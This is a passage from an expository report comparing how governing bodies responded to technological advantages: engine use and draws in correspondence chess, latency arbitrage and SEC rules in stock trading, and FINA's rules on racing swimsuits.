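The percentages make sense only as upper limits, but the rule is carelessly worded. It lists 90% "or greater" as acceptable for the first three choices, which, taken literally, would clear the players who most resemble an engine.

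Honest players can fail this test. Suppose a player matches the engine's first choice 60% of the time, well under the limit, and each result is independent of the last. Over 30 scored moves, the chance of at least one run of five matches is about 64%. Even at a 50% match rate, it is about 37%. The official need not convict on one failed standard, but the rule about runs would make many innocent games look suspicious. Permitted research makes this worse, because a player who studies databases full of computer analysis will learn to play the computer's moves.

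A careful cheat can also pass. In a game with 30 scored moves, a player rated below 2000 could copy the engine's first choice 21 times, its second choice three times and its third choice three times, and play three moves of his own. His moves would then match the engine's first choice exactly 70% of the time, its top two 80% and its top three 90%. If he also avoided playing five first choices in a row, the game would meet every standard, although an engine supplied nine-tenths of the moves. The league publishes its limits and recommends software that anyone can buy, so a cheat with days to spare can test a move before sending it. Someone who consults an engine only at two or three critical moments would be even harder to catch.

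Nobody outside the league can tell how often either error happens, because CCLA treats each case as a private dispute and does not publish complaints, analysis or decisions.

The penalties are mild, which limits the damage from a wrong verdict. A first offender loses the games in question and any cash prize, and is on probation for a year, but may still enter Traditional events. A second finding during that year excludes the player from those events for a year. To return, the player must deposit $25, which the league refunds after a year without another violation. Excluded players may still enter the league's "Advanced" events, where engines are legal. The accused can appeal to the league's president, whose decision is final.

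Even if the detection test is weak, the ban tells players what kind of game they have agreed to play, and people who play for enjoyment may keep to it without supervision. The Advanced events also let players use engines legally, which removes one motive for cheating. But this arrangement suits a league with small prizes and players who can choose their event. A world championship has one title, and a player who suspected the others of using engines would have a strong reason to use one too.

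### From twelve wins to none

Accepting engines largely settled the question of fairness for ICCF. Edwards notes that most players can afford a powerful desktop computer, so an engine gives its user little advantage. For some years, correspondence chess also remained a contest between people, because players could still win by doing better research than their opponents, with or without a machine. In one of Edwards's games, a 2014 opening book recommended castling on move 21, and so did the engines of the time. Edwards had found a rook move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for those engines to calculate.

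That room shrank quickly when engines began to use neural networks, which Edwards dates to about 2021. In the world final, he spent 37 moves manoeuvring until his opponent, Sergey Osipov, advanced a particular pawn. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rest of Edwards's plan would have taken longer than that. He tried another way, and the game ended in a draw at move 119.

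Winning scores in the world championship have fallen. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship in the 1960s with +12 (twelve more wins than losses), three points ahead of the field. Edwards won the 32nd with +2, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. Correspondence players cannot take back a legal move after sending it, so a slip in writing it down can lose a game that no engine would lose. Berliner's result was exceptional even for its time, so comparing these two scores exaggerates the decline. But Nickel (2025) reports in *Not all draws are the same* that by late 2025 about 98% of games in many tournaments were draws.

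The 33rd final began in November 2022 and ended on 11 August 2025 with 126 draws and 10 wins. All ten wins resulted from the sudden death of one competitor, the former world champion A. S. Dronov (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The ten players who received those wins drew all their other games and shared the title.

A total of 136 games means that 17 players each met all the others once. The 16 players other than Dronov drew all 120 games among themselves. The ten champions each scored 8½ points out of 16, while the remaining six scored 8 because they had drawn with Dronov, presumably before he died. The half-point difference depended on whether a player's game with Dronov was still unfinished when he died.

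An ordinary tie-break could not have helped. ICCF has long used the Sonneborn-Berger system, which adds the final scores of the opponents a player beat to half the scores of those the player drew with. Each champion had beaten Dronov, who scored 3, and had drawn with nine players on 8½ and six on 8:

3 + ½ × (9 × 8.5 + 6 × 8) = 65.25.

All ten get the same number. Comparing their games against each other would not separate them either, because those were all draws.

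The 2025 congress changed the rule for players who die during an individual event. If the player has made at least one move and has not lost a game on time, adjudicators now decide the unfinished games. If they had done this in the 33rd final and found ten more draws, all 17 players would have tied. The other results make those draws likely.

Organizers are also having trouble finding players at the top level. Tani could not assemble 17 qualified players for the 34th final, which started with 15, and he proposed postponing the 35th because he was unsure of finding enough. He does not give a reason for the shortage, but draws may be one. Lower down, the tournaments in which players earn international titles attracted 1,086 entrants in 2024, about 6% more than the year before. Entries to their five strongest classes rose by 74.5%, while entries to the five weakest fell by 29.6%, and Tani could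 not explain the difference.

### Can new scoring restore a contest?

Some players and officials have tried to redesign the contest. Edwards thought a new tie-break was promising when it was proposed at ICCF's congress in Amsterdam, which *The future of chess* (2023) dates to 20–25 August 2023. Whether or not it was adopted, the players in the 33rd final still shared their title two years later.

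Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist from Slovenia, has made a more radical proposal to distinguish between kinds of draw. Thirteen strong players were due to begin a trial of his system on the ICCF server on 15 November 2025, with $2,000 in prize money from Rutar. A win scores 5–0. A draw scores 3–1 if one side has more material left on the board and 2–2 if material is equal. Nickel, who organised the trial, describes the system as a tie-break, so it would apply only to players who finish level on ordinary points.

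Rutar gives the example of an endgame with a rook against a knight. The player with the rook usually cannot force a win, so sensible players agree to a draw, and ordinary scoring gives each half a point. Under his system, the player with the rook gets 3 points and the opponent gets 1.

Under this system, that one result would have decided the 33rd final, where ordinary scoring left ten champions tied. If every draw had been equal, each of the ten would have had one win and fifteen equal draws, for 5 + 15 × 2 = 35 points. If one game between two of them had instead ended with rook against knight, the player with the rook would have had 36 points, the opponent 34 and the other eight 35, so the player with the rook would have won the title alone.

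However, Rutar's scoring helps only if some players gain the extra material with White, or prevent it with Black, more often than others. Rutar expects the scoring to increase the advantage of White, who moves first, and says that an equal draw would be a success for Black. In a thirteen-player tournament, each player normally has White in six games and Black in six. If White won the 3–1 draw in every game, everyone would finish with 6 × 3 + 6 × 1 = 24 points and still be tied, just as they would be after twelve equal draws.

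Readers of Nickel's article disagreed about whether this was desirable. One objected that extra material is a poor measure of who stands better, and predicted that players would stop sacrificing pieces and draw even more often. The German grandmaster Karsten Müller replied that earlier tests had been promising, and guessed that the trial would produce fewer equal draws than top-level correspondence chess usually does. Another reader asked why the federation did not just ban computers, then answered that officials could detect their use only through statistics.

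Players can still use engines under the new scoring, including to pursue the smaller reward it offers when neither side can win. If programs become as reliable at keeping material level as they are at avoiding defeat, the equal draws will return.

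## How did regulators respond to traders who paid for speed?

Stock exchanges charge trading firms to keep servers inside the exchange's own data centre, a practice called co-location, and sell them direct data feeds that arrive before the public one. Both reduce latency, or delay. Exchanges could therefore see the fastest trading computers, whereas correspondence chess officials cannot see the engines that players run at home. Exchanges also make trading rules, so some of the bodies that could have limited this advantage were earning money from it.

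The SEC, which regulates US stock markets, never banned trading on superior speed. It proposed to ban one practice but did not finalize the ban, and after a crash in 2010 it wrote rules to keep markets stable. In 2016 it allowed an exchange to slow its orders down. In 2026 it proposed to repeal one of its rules, partly because it had come to believe that the rule encouraged traders to compete on speed.

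### How a fast firm profits from an old price

Futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, trade in Chicago. Funds that hold the same companies' shares trade in and around New York. The two prices should move together, so when one changes, the other has to catch up.

Suppose a dealer in New York offers 1,000 fund shares at $500.01 each when they are worth about $500.00. The futures price in Chicago then jumps, and each share is now worth $500.05. Everyone with a data feed can see that the dealer's offer is out of date, or "stale". The dealer sends the exchange a cancellation, but a faster firm's buy order arrives ten microseconds (millionths of a second) earlier. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so it sells the firm 1,000 shares at $500.01 and rejects the cancellation. The firm can lock in the difference by selling futures in Chicago.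 It gains $40 before fees, and the dealer loses $40.

This is called latency arbitrage, or sniping. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed it on the design of exchanges. In older theories of trading, a dealer loses money to traders who know something the dealer doesn't. In latency arbitrage, everyone learns the news at the same moment, but someone can still profit at the dealer's expense because the exchange has to process one message first. Faster equipment only partly protects the dealer. If ten firms, including the dealer, are equally fast, the dealer's cancellation will come first about one time in ten.

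The dealer recovers these losses from its other customers, including investors who take no part in the races, by widening the spread, the gap between the prices at which it buys and sells. If one in 20 of its trades loses $40 this way and each trade is for 1,000 shares, it must earn an extra $40 in total on the other 19, or about a fifth of a cent per share.

Firms cannot easily stop spending on speed either. Suppose two firms compete for $10 million a year in sniping profits, and the latest equipment costs $3 million. If neither buys it, each makes $5 million. If only one buys it, that firm makes $7 million and its rival makes nothing. If both buy it, each makes $2 million. Each firm does better by buying whatever its rival does, so both buy and make less than if neither had. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of research on trading, describes the race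 as a prisoner's dilemma of this kind.

### Rules that fed the race

In the 1990s and 2000s, the SEC wanted more competition and better prices. Several of its reforms also made fast computers more valuable, though rewarding speed was not its goal.

In 1996 the SEC required dealers to display customers' orders that were better than the dealers' own prices. Two years later, Regulation ATS gave electronic trading systems a legal framework, and more of them opened. In 2000 the SEC told exchanges to quote prices in decimals. Exchanges had been quoting in sixteenths of a dollar, so the smallest possible spread fell from 6.25 cents to one cent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014), a background report for the US Congress, the smaller spread reportedly made traditional dealing less profitable and increased demand for computers that could work on thin margins.

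The most important reform was Regulation NMS, a set of trading rules that the SEC adopted in 2005. Its core, Rule 611, generally bars an exchange from executing a trade at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. The rule protects only quotes that a trader can reach automatically, which gave exchanges with human floor traders a reason to automate. Until then, exchanges had up to 30 seconds to respond to an order sent through the old link between markets.

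Because prices could change while an order was travelling, the drafters allowed a trade if its price would have been acceptable at any point in the previous second. The SEC said at the time that enforcing the rule over shorter intervals would generally not be worth the cost. Ten years later, traders in London were commonly winning races by five to ten microseconds, at most a hundred-thousandth of that one-second window.

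Rule 611 also helped new exchanges open. If a new exchange displayed the best price for a share, other markets could not ignore it, so trading firms needed a connection to it, directly or through another company. A Bank of America representative told the SEC that connecting to a new exchange cost the bank about $1.5 million, plus $200,000 a year. The US had 13 stock exchanges in 2014 and has 17 now. Each displays prices that can become stale when a share's price changes elsewhere, and each can sell its own data and connections.

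Those figures come from *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), in which the SEC proposes to repeal Rule 611. Paul Atkins, one of the two commissioners who dissented from Regulation NMS in 2005, now chairs the commission.

### Flash orders and an unfinished ban

Some exchanges gave selected customers an early look at orders. Suppose an investor's order to buy arrived at one exchange when only another had the best price. Instead of sending the order on at once, the first exchange could show it to certain members for a fraction of a second, so that one of them could match the price and the exchange could keep the trade. Traders called this a flash order. Only a computer could respond in time, and the dealer who had publicly posted the best price might lose the sale.

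The practice was legal under an old exception. Exchanges normally had to include their best prices in the public data, but the SEC had exempted quotations that lasted only a moment. It had written the exception for trading floors, where a broker might shout a price that was immediately accepted or withdrawn, but electronic exchanges were now using it for a different purpose.

On 17 September 2009 the SEC unanimously proposed to remove the exception. Nasdaq and BATS, two of the largest exchange operators, had already withdrawn their flash orders amid speculation about a ban, as WatersTechnology reported in *Regulators Take Aim at Flash, High-Frequency Trading*. The SEC reopened the proposal for comment in July 2010, and its officials discussed it with a trading firm that December. No final rule appears to have followed, and the SEC's file is still headed "Proposed Rule".

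The threat of a ban still led two large exchanges to drop the practice. But they had stopped voluntarily and could start again, since the old exception remained available to every exchange.

### The crash of May 2010

By the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, had fallen by more than 300 points. It then dropped nearly 700 more within minutes and recovered most of that loss about twenty minutes later. Journalists called the episode the Flash Crash, though it had nothing to do with flash orders.

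The SEC investigated with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. On 30 September they reported that a large institution had used an automated program to sell about $4 billion of S&P 500 futures in a market already under stress. The sale exhausted the available buyers, including high-frequency traders, firms that use computers to trade very often and very quickly. Those firms then began to sell aggressively. The agencies did not blame them for the crash but questioned whether they would keep supplying bids and offers in a crisis, though some had kept trading throughout this one.

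CME, the company that ran the futures market, disputed this account because the big order was a small part of trading at the time. The Congressional Research Service also cites work by Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, who concluded that fast traders did not set off the crash but that their reactions made prices more volatile. On this evidence, regulators had much more reason to worry about fast trading in a panic than on an ordinary day.

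The market access rule of 2010 ended "naked access", in which a broker let a trading firm send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without the usual risk checks. Skipping the checks had saved time, so the rule took away some speed. The SEC had proposed it that January, before the flash crash in May, so it was not purely a response to the crash.

Exchanges also introduced circuit breakers for individual shares. The early version stopped trading after a trade at an extreme price, so a typing error could set it off. In 2012 the SEC approved a replacement, called limit up-limit down, that prevents such trades. It allows a price to differ from the share's average over the previous five minutes by up to 5%, 10% or more, depending on the share. Regulation SCI, which the SEC proposed in 2013 and adopted in November 2014, set standards for maintaining and testing exchanges' computer systems.

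None of these rules would have helped the dealer in New York. A four-cent move in a $500 share is a change of 0.008%, hundreds of times smaller than the narrowest price band, and the exchange's computers worked as intended.

### *Flash Boys* and the older offences

Public attention turned to everyday trading in the spring of 2014, when the journalist Michael Lewis published *Flash Boys*, which argued that fast traders had rigged the stock market. The Congressional Research Service reported that by June the FBI, the Justice Department, the SEC, the CFTC and officials in two states were investigating.

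Front-running, the obvious charge, fits latency arbitrage badly. In front-running, a broker learns of a customer's order and trades ahead of it. A high-frequency firm that trades for itself has no customers, and the price change it reacts to is public. Mary Jo White, then head of the SEC, said critics were confusing quick reactions to public information with early access to private orders. Prosecutors had faced a similar problem with casino computers, whose users also relied on information that anyone at the table could see.

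Officials had more success when someone was actually selling early access to information. New York's attorney general persuaded Business Wire and Marketwired, which distribute company announcements, to stop sending the announcements to high-frequency traders before the public received them.

White also told her staff to draft a rule against aggressive short-term trading when markets were fragile. The SEC never adopted one. Members of Congress proposed taxes on trades and a legal definition of high-frequency trading in futures markets, but these bills did not become law.

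### Germany and the European Union

Germany regulated the firms through its High-Frequency Trading Act, which came into force in May 2013. The Act requires firms that do high-frequency trading on their own account to hold a licence. Traders must mark orders that an algorithm generates, and exchanges must charge extra for excessive numbers of messages.

The European Union followed with MiFID II, a broad law on financial markets. The European Parliament approved it in April 2014, and it has applied since January 2018. It defines high-frequency trading, which US law had not done, and requires firms to test their algorithms, keep records of their orders and maintain controls that can stop trading when prices swing too far.

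Licensing helps regulators find and inspect firms, and testing may prevent a faulty program from flooding the market with orders. But in the New York trade, a licensed firm with a well-tested algorithm could still reach the stale offer first. Germany's charges address the problem more directly because racing produces many failed orders, but dealers also send many messages to keep their prices current, and they pay the same charge.

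### Slowing orders down

IEX, the exchange featured in *Flash Boys*, tried to change the race between traders with a speed bump that delays messages in both directions by 350 microseconds. An equal delay does not by itself protect anyone, because a fast firm's order that would have beaten a dealer's cancellation by ten microseconds still does so after both have waited 350.

The delay protects many investors on IEX because they use pegged orders, whose prices automatically follow the best price in the wider market. IEX's computer monitors the other exchanges and adjusts these orders without passing through the delay. When a fast firm spots a price change and sends an order, IEX has usually updated the pegged price before that order arrives. The delay is much less help to a dealer who posts a fixed price and has to cancel it, because IEX delays cancellations too.

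IEX applied to become a national exchange on 21 August 2015. Its application drew 474 comments, and IEX amended it five times. One dispute was over the system that passes IEX customers' orders to other exchanges. IEX agreed to put this system behind the same delay that outside brokers faced, so that it would have no head start over them. Opponents also argued that the speed bump would produce stale prices and opportunities for manipulation, according to the law firm Katten's *SEC Approves IEX as a National Securities Exchange*.

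Regulation NMS, a 2005 rule, was an obstacle to approving IEX because it protected only quotes that traders could reach immediately. The SEC had said that "immediate" ruled out any "intentional device" that delayed a response. It was thinking of slow exchanges that wanted the rule's benefits without becoming faster. On 17 June 2016, the day it approved IEX, the SEC reinterpreted the word to permit a delay too small to interfere with fair access. The approval took ten months and did not require a new rule.

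Other exchanges also proposed speed bumps, including the Chicago Stock Exchange in 2016 and Cboe's EDGA exchange in 2019. EDGA wanted to delay orders that would trade against a posted price, but let the people who had posted prices cancel them without delay. That would have directly protected the dealer in New York. The SEC rejected the proposal in 2020 because EDGA had not shown that treating the two groups differently was fair.

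### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues proposed a more thorough redesign, in which an exchange would replace continuous trading with an auction about every tenth of a second. It would collect all the orders that arrived during each interval, regardless of which came first, and execute every trade at the price where supply met demand.

This would help the New York dealer in two ways. First, a ten-microsecond advantage would matter only if the news from Chicago came in the last ten microseconds before an auction. A tenth of a second is 100,000 microseconds, so if news is equally likely to come at any time, that happens about once in 10,000 intervals. Second, when it does happen, the fast firms have to outbid one another for the dealer's 1,000 shares. A firm can't get them for $500.01 by being first if a rival will pay $500.04, so competition pushes the price towards $500.05 and the dealer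 loses little or nothing.

The three economists also put the idea to the CFTC in a letter. They argued that continuous markets rest on an implicit assumption that computers are infinitely fast, and that batches would make small crashes less likely. The claim about crashes is a prediction from theory. The Flash Crash began with a very large sale, which would still have needed buyers if the market had held an auction every tenth of a second.

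An exchange that switched to batches would lose some of its income from selling speed. If it switched alone, its prices would also stay fixed for a tenth of a second while prices elsewhere moved. A regulator could require all exchanges to switch together, but the SEC has not proposed this.

### What the races cost

For years nobody could say how much money was involved, because public market data show completed trades and posted prices but leave out failed orders. In these data, a trade that beat nine rivals by a few microseconds looks the same as one that had no rivals.

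*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses records of every message between the London Stock Exchange and its customers, which Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain. The data cover 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015, the shares of 350 large companies and about 2.2 billion messages, including notices to traders that they were too late. A single clock stamped each message as it reached the outer edge of the exchange's network, after which the sender could no longer influence its speed.

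The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade on or cancel the same quote within a very short window and at least one succeeded and one failed. In their main analysis, this window averaged about 200 microseconds and never exceeded 500. For a typical share among the 100 largest, they found 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The first loser was most often five to ten microseconds behind the winner. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than the loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange reversed the order.

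Six firms won 82% of the races. They accounted for about 80% of the trading against stale quotes but had posted only about 42% of those quotes, so they traded against other firms' stale quotes more than other firms traded against theirs. The average race was worth only about £2, and in roughly one in five the winner lost money within a second.

These small sums add up because races made up more than a fifth of all trading. Race profits equalled 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of trading outside races, or £53 on a £1 million purchase. Investors' trading costs, measured by the spread, were a little over three basis points. The researchers calculate that eliminating latency arbitrage would cut this cost by 17%. Applying the London rate to trading volumes elsewhere, they estimate that race profits from shares worldwide were about $4.8 billion in 2018.

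The results depend heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race.

| Time allowed | Races per large share per day | Share of trading in races | Fall in cost without races | World total, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 7% | $2.3 billion |
| Main estimate | 537 | 21% | 17% | $4.8 billion |
| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 42% | $8.4 billion |

The longest window includes contests between the fastest firms and much slower ones, and some of the closely timed orders it captures may not be races. But even the longest window misses firms that saw they were too late and so did not send an order.

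The London figures are much more reliable than the worldwide one, which is based on the assumption that other markets resemble London. About $2.8 billion of the worldwide figure comes from the three largest US exchange groups. But TABB Group, a research firm cited by the Congressional Research Service, estimated that US high-frequency traders' total revenue in 2014 was only about $1.3 billion. The years differ and winners of races need not be high-frequency firms, but the gap is a reason to treat the worldwide figure as a rough guide. Budish also co-wrote both the case for batch auctions and the study that measures their benefit, so a replication by other researchers would be valuable.

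Such a replication needs the failed messages. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of CME's futures market, finds orders arriving within microseconds of one another and gives races as the leading explanation. It cannot confirm this because CME's public feed, like other public feeds, omits failed messages.

### The case for fast traders

Defenders of fast traders point out that ordinary trading has become much cheaper. Many high-frequency firms are dealers themselves, and a dealer who can update prices quickly runs less risk and can offer a narrower spread. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld found in 2011 that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. Surveys of the research, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, generally find that high-frequency trading appears to have reduced spreads and helped prices absorb news.

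Some large investors also agreed. AQR, which manages long-term investments, thought fast traders had probably reduced its costs, and added that the loudest complaints came from slower traders "who used to win the races". BlackRock, the largest US fund manager, welcomed fast trading but opposed what it called predatory practices. But in a 2014 survey of 357 people in the investment industry, just over half considered high-frequency trading harmful.

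The timing of the fall in costs weakens the argument based on it. Aquilina and colleagues note that costs fell mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when computers were replacing people and exchanges were adopting decimal prices. Firms were not yet competing over microseconds. So the benefits of automation do not show that the last few microseconds of speed help anyone except the firm that has them.

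A better test came in 2012, when Canadian regulators raised the fees on all market messages. This affected high-frequency traders most because they send the most messages. Message traffic on the Toronto Stock Exchange fell by 30%, and spreads widened by about 10%. This supports the defenders, since discouraging fast traders made quoted prices worse. But researchers who studied the change found no significant effect on large investors' overall trading costs. Small investors' total costs also stayed the same, although they lost more on trades within the day. The fee applied to useful messages, such as a dealer's price updates, as well as to attempts at sniping, so the results show the effect of discouraging fast trading in general rather than of removing the reward for being first.

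Both sides can be right, because the same firm may narrow the spread when it posts prices and widen it when it snipes other firms' outdated prices. Aquilina and colleagues accept that automated trading has clear benefits and say that ordinary households saving for retirement need not worry about latency arbitrage. They object that large investors pay noticeably more than they need to, and that the money supports a speed contest of little use to anyone but the competing firms.

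### The proposal to repeal Rule 611

Recent US policy has moved away from detailed rules about how shares should trade. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew several pending proposals, including the Order Competition Rule, which would have put many small investors' orders up for brief auctions (LexBlog, *SEC Formally Withdraws Various Proposed Rules*, 2025). A December 2024 reform that cuts the minimum price step for some shares to half a cent survives, but the SEC has postponed it until November 2026.

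On 11 June 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 611. In *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026), the law firm Sidley called this potentially one of the most significant changes to US share trading in two decades. The SEC now says the rule helped spread trading across too many exchanges, created opportunities for latency arbitrage and encouraged huge spending on speed. It also suspects that the rule pushed exchanges towards the same first-come, first-served design and discouraged them from trying others.

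Citadel Securities, one of the largest trading firms, opposes the repeal. It told the SEC in August that the repeal would make it easier for brokers to bypass the best public prices, leaving traders with less reason to post them. It estimated that the repeal would save only about $250,000 a day in compliance costs, according to *华尔街巨头Citadel反对SEC废除股票最佳执行规则* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网. Citadel suggested protecting prices only on exchanges above a minimum size. Comments closed on 17 August, and Lyudvig (2026) reports in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* that proposed changes to Regulation NMS could come in early 2027.

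The SEC's account of its own rule is plausible, but most of its evidence on the speed race comes from market participants' letters and remarks at public meetings. The London data suggest that the rule is at most part of the cause. Britain has no equivalent of Rule 611, yet traders there still raced about once a minute for every large share, because the London exchange, like US exchanges, traded continuously and served whoever came first. Repealing the rule would let US exchanges try other ways of trading, including in batches, but it would not give them a reason to stop selling speed. It could also hurt IEX, since other markets would no longer have to respect the prices behind its speed bump.

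## How did sports federations respond to faster suits, shoes and rackets?

Swimming's world federation, FINA (now World Aquatics), had a conflict of interest similar to that of the stock exchanges, which earned money from an advantage their own rules could have limited. Speedo, the leading maker of racing suits, was FINA's exclusive swimwear sponsor from 2004 to 2008, according to Spurrell's *Swimming's Flip Turn* (2026), a law article on the suits' history. But FINA already had a rule that seemed to forbid suits that made swimmers faster. Rule 10.7 barred swimmers from wearing any "device that may aid his speed, buoyancy or endurance", listing webbed gloves, flippers and fins as examples.

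### The Fastskin and Rule 10.7

In October 1999 Speedo and Adidas presented full-body suits to FINA's Bureau, the committee that runs the federation between its congresses. Speedo's suit, the Fastskin, was made of ridged fabric modelled on shark skin and fit tightly enough to compress the muscles. Speedo claimed the suit could improve times by up to 3%. On 8 October the Bureau decided that the suits broke no rule, provided every competitor could get one.

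FINA had never applied Rule 10.7, its ban on devices that aid speed, to a swimsuit. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Advisory opinion CAS 2000/C/267 Australian Olympic Committee (AOC)* (2000) records FINA's explanation of why the ban did not cover a suit sold on its speed. FINA said that a swimsuit was a costume, and that its rule on costumes required only good moral taste, suitability for the sport and opaque fabric. It said a "device" was something a swimmer added to the costume, like the flippers and fins in the rule's examples.

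This is a fair reading of the words, since examples often narrow a general term, but it fits the rule's apparent purpose less well. If the rule exists to stop equipment from making swimmers faster, it hardly matters whether the equipment is a fin or a swimsuit. Fuller used the example of a truck in a park to argue that people apply a rule by asking what it is for, and that argument would count against FINA here.

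In March 2000 the Australian Olympic Committee asked the court for advice because it worried that swimmers who missed selection for the Sydney Games might challenge rivals who had qualified in the suits. Swimming World's *Bodysuits May Signal End to Speedo's Sponsorship of Australian Team* reported that FINA declined to join the request and that its officials said they would ignore an unfavourable opinion. The committee also had a commercial interest, because Speedo was its longest-running sponsor.

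The arbitrator, Richard McLaren, gave his opinion on 1 May 2000. He found that the Bureau's decision amounted to an approval and would bind everyone until a FINA congress changed it. He declined to say whether the suit was a device because, in his view, rules about how athletes race are "game rules", and a federation is normally the final judge of what its game rules mean. The court would step in if a federation misread its constitution, harmed an individual athlete's rights, acted in bad faith, ignored its procedures or reached a decision that no reasonable body could reach. McLaren had no evidence that FINA had done any of these.

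This was a request for advice, though Spurrell describes it as a failed appeal. McLaren never found that the suit complied with Rule 10.7 and left that judgement to FINA. The Independent's *Bodysuits ruling still not resolved* reported a complaint by John Coates, the Australian committee's president, that the opinion had muddled the issue further.

Swimmers wearing Speedo's Fastskin won 83% of the swimming medals at the Sydney Olympics and set 13 of the 15 world records. These figures exaggerate the suit's effect, because Speedo sponsored strong teams such as the United States and Australia and gave their swimmers customised versions. Swimmers had mainly complained about access to the suit. USA Swimming first barred it from its Olympic trials because too few people could get one, and the complaints faded once most leading swimmers had it.

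### The LZR Racer

Speedo's next two models were little faster than the first, but the LZR Racer, launched on 12 February 2008, was a much bigger change. The Fastskin's surface was meant to reduce friction with the water. With the LZR, Speedo concentrated on form drag, the resistance caused by the shape of the body, as Physics Today's *Low-drag suit propels swimmers* (2008) explains. Panels of polyurethane, a plastic, squeezed the chest, thighs and other places where form drag was greatest. The rest of the suit was a light woven fabric that Speedo chose after a NASA engineer tested more than 60 materials in a wind tunnel. Ultrasonic vibrations bonded the pieces together, so the suit needed no stitching.

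Speedo said the suit had 5% less drag than its previous model and did not add buoyancy. Critics suspected that the suit's plastic also trapped air, which would help the swimmer float. The suit cost about $550, took half an hour or more to put on, and lost its grip after a few races.

Since 2005 FINA had required manufacturers to submit suits for approval, and its rule on materials referred to "fabrics", which did not clearly include plastic panels. On 27 February 2008, two weeks after the LZR's launch, FINA revised the rule to permit layered fabrics. Rutemiller writes in *FINA's Defining Moment in History* that the new wording accommodated polyurethane, which the LZR and a suit from the American company TYR already contained. The Italian manufacturer Diana had complained that FINA had earlier refused to let it use similar materials. Arena, also Italian, said it would have invested differently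 if it had known what the rule allowed.

FINA met the manufacturers in Manchester that April. By FINA's account, they agreed that the rules had never limited suits to fabric in the strict sense. FINA also asked the manufacturers to propose extra criteria and methods for testing them.

Dampf (2008), in *Swimming*, reported for the Associated Press that swimmers had set 19 world records since the launch of the LZR suit, 18 of them while wearing it. FINA said it knew of no scientific proof that the suit helped, and the executive director of USA Swimming saw no problem. Italy's head coach, Alberto Castagnetti, called the suits "technological doping" and pointed out that many of the records came from swimmers ranked fifth or sixth. Italy had barred the new suits from its national championships, but Castagnetti said his team would not go to the Olympics at a disadvantage.

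In June FINA approved new suits from Arena, Adidas and Mizuno in time for the Beijing Olympics. Many swimmers still wanted Speedo's LZR, and some broke contracts with other brands to wear it. Nike let its swimmers race in it. Swimmers wearing the LZR set 23 of the 25 world records in Beijing and won 94% of the gold medals. As in Sydney, these shares partly reflect how many of the best swimmers had chosen the suit.

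### From the Dubai Charter to the ban

The LZR was only partly polyurethane, but within a year rivals were selling faster suits made entirely of it, including Arena's X-Glide and Adidas's Hydrofoil. In March 2009 FINA responded with the Dubai Charter, its first numerical limits on suits. Suits could not be thicker than 1 millimetre, provide more than 1 newton of buoyancy (enough to support about 100 grams) or trap air. Swimming World's *FINA Releases Information on FINA Bureau Meeting, Approves Speedsuit Restriction Proposal* (2009) reported that an independent laboratory at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne would do the testing.

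Only ten of the 348 suits that manufacturers submitted failed the thickness and buoyancy tests, according to Swimming World's *FINA Posts Final Approved Swimwear List for 2009; 199/202 Discrepancy Resolved* (2009). FINA approved 202 and sent back 136 for possible air trapping, including two record-setting Italian suits, the X-Glide and the Jaked J01. The manufacturer blueseventy objected that its suits had passed both tests in the laboratory, that air trapping could not be measured, and that other companies had won approval with the same fabric.

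FINA largely conceded the point a month later. In June, FINA (2009) said that proving how much air a suit trapped during a race would require new test methods and considerable time. It also considered manufacturers' existing production and stocks. It therefore gave suits the benefit of reasonable doubt and approved a modified X-Glide, the J01, the Hydrofoil and blueseventy's suits for the world championships in Rome. It kept the limits on thickness and buoyancy.

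When FINA's members met in Rome in July, they stopped trying to decide which plastic suits to allow. On 23 July they added the word "swimsuit" to Rule 10.7, which ended the argument that a suit was not a device. The next day they voted 168 to 6 for an American proposal to allow only textile suits that covered much less of the body, although nobody had yet defined "textile". The Associated Press (2009) reported that a British amendment put the new limits in the by-laws, which the Bureau could revise at short notice, instead of the general rules, which came up for discussion only every four years.

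Within days the Bureau issued a provisional definition: natural or synthetic yarns that are woven, knitted or braided, but not fused together. It also tightened the numerical limits for 2010, but left a scientific group to refine them.

| | Dubai Charter, March 2009 | Rules announced for 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Men's coverage | Shoulders to ankles | Navel to knees |
| Women's coverage | Shoulders to ankles | Shoulders to knees |
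| Material | Plastic allowed if it trapped no air | Textile only |
| Maximum thickness | 1 mm | 0.8 mm |
| Maximum buoyancy | 1 newton | 0.5 newtons |
| Minimum permeability | None | More than 80 litres per square metre per second |

FINA (2009) set a permeability limit for the material when stretched by 25%. The limit requires a suit to let water or air through, so solid plastic would fail. FINA also promised to use only tests with measurable results, which dealt with blueseventy's complaint.

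The Rome championships went ahead under the old limits. Paul Biedermann, a German who had finished fifth in the 200-metre freestyle in Beijing, won the event in an X-Glide. He beat Michael Phelps, who wore an LZR, and took 0.96 seconds off Phelps's world record. Biedermann gave the suit much of the credit. Phelps's coach threatened to withdraw Phelps from competition until the ban began. FINA had said the ban might not take effect until April or May, but on 31 July it set the date at 1 January 2010, partly in response to the threat, according to the Associated Press's *FINA moves up bodysuit ban to Jan. 1* (2009).

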